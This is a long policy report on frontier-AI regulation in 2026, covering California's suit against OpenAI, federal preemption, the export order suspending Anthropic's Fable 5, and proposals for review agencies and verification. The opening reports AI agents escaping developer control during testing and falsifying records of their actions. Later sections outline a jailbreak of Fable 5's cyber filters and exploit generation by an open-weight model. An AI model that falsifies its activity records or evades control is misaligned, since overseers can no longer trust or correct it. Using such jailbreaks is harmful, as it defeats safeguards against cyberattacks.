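Without a licensing law, California has turned to much older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

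The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business.

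The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the at least 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe about $265,000. If it counted a million misled users as separate violations, they would owe $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the clause on models that deceive their developer, which applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions, so OpenAI could have had a duty to report under that clause.

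OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. His first point is a better argument for writing one rule for every developer than for having a judge design safeguards for one of them, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

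Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze frontier development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). If a court granted the freeze, it would impose something close to the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill without a vote in Congress.

### Federal law and state law

AI companies and many Republicans want one national rule instead of separate rules in each state. In 2025, supporters sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, then offered five years as a compromise. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to drop the moratorium. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

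Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months after the order, states were still passing more AI laws, though usually narrower ones than before. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, in effect handing that regulation to Congress. States would keep most regulation of how people use AI and could still enforce laws that apply to every business.

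The Future of Privacy Forum expects the laws in California, New York and Illinois to be the most affected. For other laws, it would be hard to tell what counts as regulating development. A state could probably still restrict how companies offer chatbots to children, but a law that required companies to train the chatbots differently might count. Bonta's suit would have a good chance of surviving, because unfair competition and public nuisance laws apply to every industry. Companies might therefore lose the clear duties in SB 53 but still face less predictable ones under these general laws.

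Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the three-year limit on state laws. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the issue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions whether transparency and accountability are enough to govern frontier risks and whether the draft leaves states enough room.

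SB 53 already contains a way to avoid duplication without Congress overriding state laws. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with the state law by following the federal rule. California keeps its own law in case Congress or a later president weakens the federal rule. If every state did this, companies would have a single reporting procedure, but states would have to agree on which federal rules were strict enough.

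Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to expect light rules. On that reasoning, publication, incident reporting and perhaps audits have a realistic chance before 2029, but licensing probably does not.

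### Britain's decision to wait

The British government has also put off a law on frontier models. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

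Waiting makes some sense for Britain because its most important AI suppliers are foreign. A strict law might lead them to release models there later, and AISI already gets to test many of those models with their developers' consent. But principles agreed by governments as far apart as the United States and China are likely to be vague, and they would still need national laws to bind a company. Britain could require incident reports in the meantime with little diplomatic friction, since developers that operate in Europe or California already have to prepare them.

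## Existing legal powers and the June 2026 export order

Congress has not passed a law that lets the government block a dangerous model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to take two frontier models off the market. That law is one of four existing powers relevant to advanced AI. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that the government could not build a full system for tracking and licensing AI from powers like these, though it might achieve parts of one.

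### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and has since widened its definition of "national defense" to cover many kinds of emergency. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies when necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Executive Order 14110 relied mainly on this section to require reports on large training runs. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Developers could use it to agree on a common pace for larger training runs, which they might otherwise be afraid to discuss with competitors.

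Title I is stronger. To promote the national defence, the president can require companies to fill certain orders first and can allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory the government could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met its safety conditions. LawAI considers this unlikely, because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used Title I to get more masks and ventilators, not to restrict production. Under Title III, the government can pay for extra production that the president finds essential to national defence, and it could attach security conditions to the money.

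Opponents of Executive Order 14110 argued that the act is about production rather than restriction. LawAI finds that argument legally dubious but considers the order's open-ended reporting requirement unusual, because BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry. The powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so a new order would depend on a later extension.

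### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items, and can also require licences for particular customers or uses, such as weapons programmes. Sharing technology within the United States can count as an export too. If a company shows controlled technology to an engineer on a temporary visa in California, this counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

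BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule. It can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

The finding that BIS must make depends on the rule the letter is based on. One of the rules it used in June requires an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. The export regulations generally don't cover software that its maker has published without restrictions, so they are of little use against open-weight models.

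### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury already uses this power to restrict some cloud services for Russia, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Those restrictions are a closer precedent for cutting off a hosted AI model than most export controls are.

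However, the Berman Amendment prevents the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also points to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs that the administration had imposed with its emergency powers. The major questions doctrine was central to that decision. It requires the executive branch to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A court could apply the same reasoning to an emergency order about AI.

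### Supply-chain risk and the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A supply-chain risk designation keeps a supplier out of government systems. The Defense Department can issue one under either a defence procurement law or the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws require officials to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law stops the supplier from selling to the public.

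The Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In its brief filed in Washington, Anthropic (2026) stresses that the two designations rest on separate laws. Each law has its own route to court, so the company sued twice. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 act lets a supplier go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

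- **26 March:** A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocks the designation under the procurement law.
- **8 April:** The Washington court refuses to suspend the other designation, although it expects Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).
- **August:** The San Francisco judge rules against the Pentagon, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.
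- **25 September:** The Washington court upholds the remaining designation by two votes to one.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because each concerns a different law. The designation still in force is enough on its own to keep Claude, Anthropic's family of models, out of the Pentagon. Contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work either, although MeriTalk reported in April that they could still use it elsewhere.

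At the hearing in May, the judges asked whether the "black box" nature of Claude justified the designation and whether the Pentagon could have ended the contract less drastically, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could try a similar argument against any other developer whose models it has built into its systems.

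In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are fairly weak evidence for a forecast.

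### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before its release. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company as saying that the US government had approved the release.

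Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, then found a jailbreak, or a way around the filters. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

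The letter described the danger only in general terms, as a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a fuller account, summarised in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) quotes a White House official calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

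Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write one exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about whether the same technique would have worked on harder targets. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's position in an open letter. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, but officials did not publicly disclose a specific threat.

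### What ended the restriction

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government early access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

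It is hard to tell whether the filter or the promises mattered more. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter was probably not the whole reason.

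### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order treated access to a model on an American server as an export if the user was foreign. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel. The order departed from the advice BIS had given on remote computing since 2009, and the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control such access.

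Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but thinks it depends on what the order controls. Model weights are the easiest case, since they are plainly a technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff rather than its users. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that could include instructions for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign access is harder to justify, because the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users.

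The Harvard analysis is more sceptical. For a foreigner inside the United States, the rules cover only a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the reply. The government could answer that distillation lets a competitor copy much of a model's ability from its replies alone. But the rules let companies share a compiled program with such a foreigner, even though an expert might be able to reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not count as a release, the possibility of distillation should not either. This is a good argument from the text, but a court might still treat distillation differently because Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers are doing it.

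The order's breadth was another weakness. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. BIS's November rule on remote access avoids much of this dispute because it regulates chips that companies ship abroad.

### The customer lawsuit and the free speech claim

Legion LegalTech, which makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export and emergency powers laws allow, and also relied on the major questions doctrine.

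Its closest argument to a free speech claim was that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which the Berman Amendment protects partly to uphold the free access to information valued under the First Amendment. The Berman Amendment limits the emergency powers law, but Lutnick had relied on the export law. The Harvard analysis identifies a plausible defence in the export rules' exception for published software, but that exception seems hard to apply to a model whose weights Anthropic keeps secret.

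Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court ruled on Legion's arguments, so the government could send a similar letter to another developer under the same uncertain law.

### The case for the order

The export letter took effect within hours, and the government had few other ways to act quickly. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, the agencies had not finished its review framework, and the review was voluntary. The government could have used the Defense Production Act to obtain test results, but probably not to order a shutdown. The Berman Amendment would have been an obstacle to using emergency powers, and a supply-chain designation would have affected only government work.

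*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the argument for that speed. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical facts later. Thousands of hours of testing had not prevented this jailbreak, which suggests that the government also needs some power to act after a release, however good its earlier tests are.

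This is a strong argument for a suspension of a few days, since nobody can take back an exploit once a hostile state has it, but a weaker one for an order that lasted 18 days. Nationality was also a poor way to limit the danger. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak, while it cut off foreign defenders who were using Mythos 5.

Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary review. That probably makes them more likely to take part, but they still cannot tell what would trigger a letter. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

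### A review agency with graduated remedies

Rasser, an executive at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency and give the government a new emergency power to act on the agency's findings. Officials would otherwise have to keep using laws that fit badly, and if they had the new power but no agency, they could act on claims that nobody had verified.

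The agency would build on CAISI and review frontier models for 30 days before release, mostly in parallel with developers' own tests. If someone reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim before the government could impose a temporary order. Outside experts would then have to confirm the finding, and the agency would have to publish or issue a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and the company could challenge it in court. The remedies would depend on the problem:

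| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to someone misusing the model | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review by several agencies |

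In June, the agency would first have had to decide whether Anthropic's or Sacks's account of the jailbreak was right. If it had accepted Anthropic's, the company would have had to patch Fable 5, and customers need not have lost access. If it had accepted Sacks's, the agency would have restricted the model, but hostile users might have had up to three days to exploit the jailbreak while the agency checked. A power to suspend a model briefly during the 72-hour review would prevent this, but would interrupt some customers' access needlessly.

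Sceptics doubt that anyone can review a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser replies that the agency would only need to check one specific claim against results it already had from the earlier review. That seems feasible for a jailbreak like Amazon's if the agency has enough staff. CAISI has only about 30, and Rasser suggests funding of $100 million a year.

The Atlantic Council proposal would divide the work among existing agencies instead. BIS could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, based on public criteria. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. This might be easier to set up than a new agency. However, the June order lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit alone would not have shortened it.

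Critics of Rasser's plan expect that AI companies will capture the agency or that presidents will politicise it. CAISI's history supports the second concern, since its work has changed with the administration and the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser accepts this but argues that the current system is worse. He says that Amazon's chief executive privately complained to a cabinet secretary about a competitor, and that the government acted without independent validation or a public written record. Kessler denies that the order was based on a phone call. Amazon also had a reason not to exaggerate the danger, because it had invested in Anthropic.

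Rasser proposes to protect the agency from capture through fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, unclassified findings, several competing evaluators, conflict-of-interest rules, and funding from Congress rather than industry fees. These measures would help, but he goes too far in claiming that the risk would be "strictly less" than it is now. An agency that reviewed every frontier model would have many more chances to favour a company than officials who occasionally send an export letter.

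Fixed terms may also offer less protection than he expects. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Public findings look more durable, because a new leader who wanted to help a favoured company would have to explain why the agency's earlier evidence was wrong.

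## How the options compare on coverage, cost and side effects

A government with limited staff and money cannot adopt every measure at once. Few of the measures have run long enough to produce results, so studies that compare them mostly rely on expert opinion.

### What experts prefer

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists, out of 303 invited, on 27 measures that AI developers could take. For each measure, respondents said how far they agreed that it would reduce four kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and disruption of critical sectors. Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70 to 91 per cent agreement depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release got 70 to 86 per cent, and outside audits before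 release got 62 to 87 per cent.

The order of these three means little. Even in a random sample of 76 people, a score of 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. This sample was not random, and people from industry made up only 8 per cent of it, compared with 17 per cent of those invited.

The wording of the question is a bigger limitation, because respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. These assumptions exclude the main weakness of incident reporting, which is that a company may hide its incidents. Uuk and colleagues also largely left out costs, and they warn that respondents who agreed a measure would work did not necessarily want it adopted.

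*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier survey that got 51 responses from 92 invitations, about half of them from people at AI companies. Respondents rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For outside audits of models, 98 per cent agreed. Registering large training runs with a government averaged 1.1, and notifying a government before release averaged 0.9, one of the five lowest scores but still close to 1 ("somewhat agree"). Schuett and colleagues suspect that their general wording raised agreement overall but may have lowered it for registration, because they did not specify which government body would receive the information.

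In the 2023 survey nobody disagreed with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In the 2024 survey only 9 per cent of respondents, or about seven people, called them infeasible, but that was more than for any other measure. The checks in both surveys were on people who use a model, not on companies that rent chips, so the results are weak evidence about Egan and Heim's scheme. Both surveys also focused on what developers should do, so they did not cover chip tracking or critical infrastructure.

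*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds in mid-2024. The experts broadly agreed that enforcement would do more than technical detail or scope to keep AI regulation useful as the technology changed. Uuk's respondents had to assume that enforcement would be competent. The European experts also thought that the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. Only three of the 41 responses came from industry.

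*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to include the missing costs. Its method weighs a policy's expected effect, experts' judgment of its cost, and how much the public wants it. The expected effect is a forecast from language model simulations rather than a measurement.

Janet Egan, who co-wrote the KYC scheme for cloud providers, has since argued for building the government's capacity before settling on rules. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, her November 2025 report with Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, calls for the capacity to know what AI can do, change policy quickly, and respond to incidents. Its nine recommendations include protection for whistleblowers, regular exercises with companies, and a plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails.

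These recommendations are the authors' judgement and do not come from a test of alternatives. The events of June 2026 support planning ahead, because officials who wanted to act on a jailbreak had no power designed for that purpose and used an export letter instead. They may face similar decisions again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that closed two days before that letter, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

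### The measures side by side

| Measure | What the government would learn | Whom it would miss | What it depends on | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber testing and review before release | What a model can do in an attack | Developers that decline, open-weight models, models for internal use | Developers' consent and good tests | Voluntary in the US |
| Reports of large training runs | Who is training large models, and when | Efficient or distilled models below the threshold | Honest reports | No general federal duty; required in the EU above 10^25 FLOP |
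| Identity checks by cloud providers | Who rents many chips | Companies that own their chips | Providers' records and US control of chip supply | No general US duty; licence rule for overseas data centres since November |
| Location checks on chips | Whether exported chips are where they should be | Chips already smuggled, Chinese chips, remote users | Cooperation from chipmakers and owners | In the defence bill, not yet law |
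| Usage records or limits built into chips | How much compute a run uses | Older chips and chips from other suppliers | Tamper-resistant hardware that does not exist yet | No requirement |
| Critical infrastructure designation | Risks and incidents at data centres | Sites abroad, thefts that disrupt nothing | CISA's staff and budget | No separate US sector for data centres |
| Safety and security standards | Whether a company follows agreed procedures | Companies that do not adopt them | Qualified auditors and sound measurement | Mostly voluntary |
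| Safety plans and incident reports | How a developer manages risk, and some of what goes wrong | Smaller developers, incidents outside the legal definition | Honest disclosure and enforcement | In force in California; from January in New York |
| Licensing | Test results before every release | Foreign developers, stolen weights | Good tests and a well-staffed regulator | Not enacted |
| Emergency export orders | Nothing new, since officials act on what they already know | American users, published weights | A disputed reading of export law | Used in June; no court has ruled on it |

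Some of these options can cover each other's gaps. A developer that owns its chips avoids a cloud provider's identity checks but would still have to report a large training run. If a developer rents chips and lies in its report, the government could catch it by checking the provider's records. The hardest case is a dishonest developer with its own data centre, because the government would need inspections, an employee willing to talk, or chips that keep reliable records.

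### What the measures would cost

Published estimates cover only some of the measures and count different things. The most uncertain estimate concerns chips that rival states could trust to check one another's AI work. It comes from *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

| Measure | Estimate | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
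| Reports of large training runs | 5,000 hours a year for all companies (BIS) | Officials' time to read and check the reports |
| Location checks on chips | Less than $1 million over several years for the servers (Brass and Aarne) | Changes to chips and software, lost sales |
| Defences for data centres | At least $2 billion by 2030 (American Security Project) | The cost of running a new sector |
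| Larger federal testing centre | $100 million a year for three years (draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act) | What developers would pay auditors |
| Chip-based checks between states | From tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility" (UN Scientific Advisory Board) | Inspections and diplomacy |

Reporting is cheap. At $200 an hour, BIS's figure of 5,000 hours a year would cost $1 million, or 1 per cent of a single $100 million training run. There seems to be no official or academic estimate of the full cost of identity checks on compute customers, the federal review of models, or licensing.

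These figures exclude delays and lost business, which may be the largest costs. After the November export rule, lenders slowed or reconsidered $7.8 billion of loans for Asian data centres. The resulting losses would be smaller than the loans themselves, but even a small percentage of that sum would be many times the cost of the reporting system.

### Open-weight and foreign models

American law can bind American developers, and chip controls can slow foreign ones, but neither can withdraw model weights that a Chinese company has published. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

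Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary with the skill and the test. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. In August, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). For general ability, Epoch AI reported in May that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year.

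These figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that public test questions end up in training data, whether or not developers intend it.

A gap of six and a half months between the best closed and open models is substantial while progress is fast. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open ones can. But restricting a closed model gives defenders only about half a year before open models catch up.

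Some AI models that anyone can download already have dangerous skills. Epoch AI gave one of them, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Delivering fixes to users as soon as they become public would help prevent such attacks, but reviewing closed American models would not.

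Oversight of models in use has similar limits. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict such models and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Anyone with the weights can also train a model to stop refusing requests, although controls on the platform that hosts it may still work.

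Those platform controls could still reach many users of the largest open-weight models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 750 billion weights needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, or about 19 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that many, so most would have to rent them. But 19 chips is far below the 750 or so that BIS treats as significant, and checking everyone who rents 19 would cover a great many ordinary customers. Compressed versions of the model would need even fewer chips.

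### Sensitive data, small firms and political misuse

Together, these measures would give agencies access to unreleased models, lists of unrepaired software flaws, and the identities of companies renting large amounts of compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. Capacity indicates what a country could train and how soon, and a list of locations would help an enemy choose targets. Agencies could reduce the danger by testing models on the developer's premises and deleting records they no longer need, though they would then have less evidence in a later dispute.

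Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance costs to be a small fraction of what a frontier developer spends. That estimate is reasonable for a company that can afford a frontier training run, but it does not cover the other businesses that have to comply. BIS's limit of about 750 chips affects fairly small cloud companies, which have to investigate customers' indirect owners without the legal staff of Amazon or Microsoft. Differing national rules add to the burden, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incompatible standards can also fragment markets and make safety measures less effective.

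Governments could also use monitoring to reward allies or punish critics. US officials have already approved one model's early customers individually, without publishing their criteria. The risk grows as monitoring becomes more detailed. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. A government worried about such misuse should therefore prefer collecting information about chips and training runs to collecting records of conversations.

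A monitoring system may also outlast the government that built it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Many foreign policy experts fear the opposite problem, that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to supervise them. Brandt and Segal's 2026 survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, found that regulatory capture was among the main concerns. Published criteria and court review would help with both dangers, because they make favours and reprisals easier to challenge.

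### Which measures need other countries

A country that regulates alone may drive companies to places with weaker rules, and it remains exposed to models built elsewhere. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists drawbacks of international coordination: slow negotiations, less national control, and fewer chances to learn from different approaches.

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance* assesses nine policy areas against four reasons for states to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to avoid rules, differences in governments' ability to regulate, and the need for compatible standards. It finds strong benefits from cooperation in five areas, including oversight of compute providers, model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed benefits in the other four, including chip distribution. These ratings are reasoned judgements, since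 no country has tried most of these forms of cooperation.

Belfield makes chips much more central. He compares domestic regulation with three international designs:

- An International AI Agency would harmonise national rules and monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.
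- A joint project by the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training at heavily secured sites.

The disagreement over chips arises partly because the works address different questions. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, so they can restrict exports without a broad treaty or offer chips as a reward for joining one. Belfield points out that each of the sensitive goods controlled by nuclear suppliers has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

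Belfield's comparison is also a judgement rather than a test, and it assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. He accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for all four designs. Another weakness of the nuclear analogy is that AI models, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied easily, so a chip agreement could limit who trains the next frontier model but not who runs one that has already been published.

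### What outsiders can verify

Rival states would want proof that the others were keeping an agreement. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, outsiders can check, now or in the near future, how much compute a developer has, where it is, how much of it goes to training, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures. They cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings, because researchers do not understand them well enough. An inspector could therefore confirm that a developer ran a test for deception, but not that the model has no hidden tendency to deceive.

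The board describes four ways to check without learning too much:

- **Confidential computing.** A developer supplies a model and an evaluator supplies a set of tests. A protected chip runs code that both have approved and reveals only the result. Recent chips can already do some of this, but probably not securely against every state.
- **Sealed meters.** Inspectors fit a data centre with tamper-detecting monitors for power use and network traffic. These cannot show what the chips are computing. They could, however, supply more trustworthy readings to a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, which a dishonest owner could otherwise fool with false data.
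- **Next-generation chips.** Designers would build verification into the chip itself, so that it could prove, or even enforce, any property of a computation without revealing secrets. This might withstand even physical tampering by a state, but the board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and install widely.
- **Neutral data centres.** The parties jointly build and guard a site where they run the most sensitive computations.

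Until such chips exist, meters and neutral sites look more useful between rivals than confidential computing alone, which may not withstand attacks by the parties themselves. None of the four would find a secret data centre, so an agreement would still need intelligence or chip records.

A treaty would also need careful definitions. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by LawAI, notes that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that came down before completing a full orbit, and it and the United States did not agree to ban these until 1979. Developers might similarly evade a limit on the compute in a "training run" by splitting one run into several.

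### The talks of 2026

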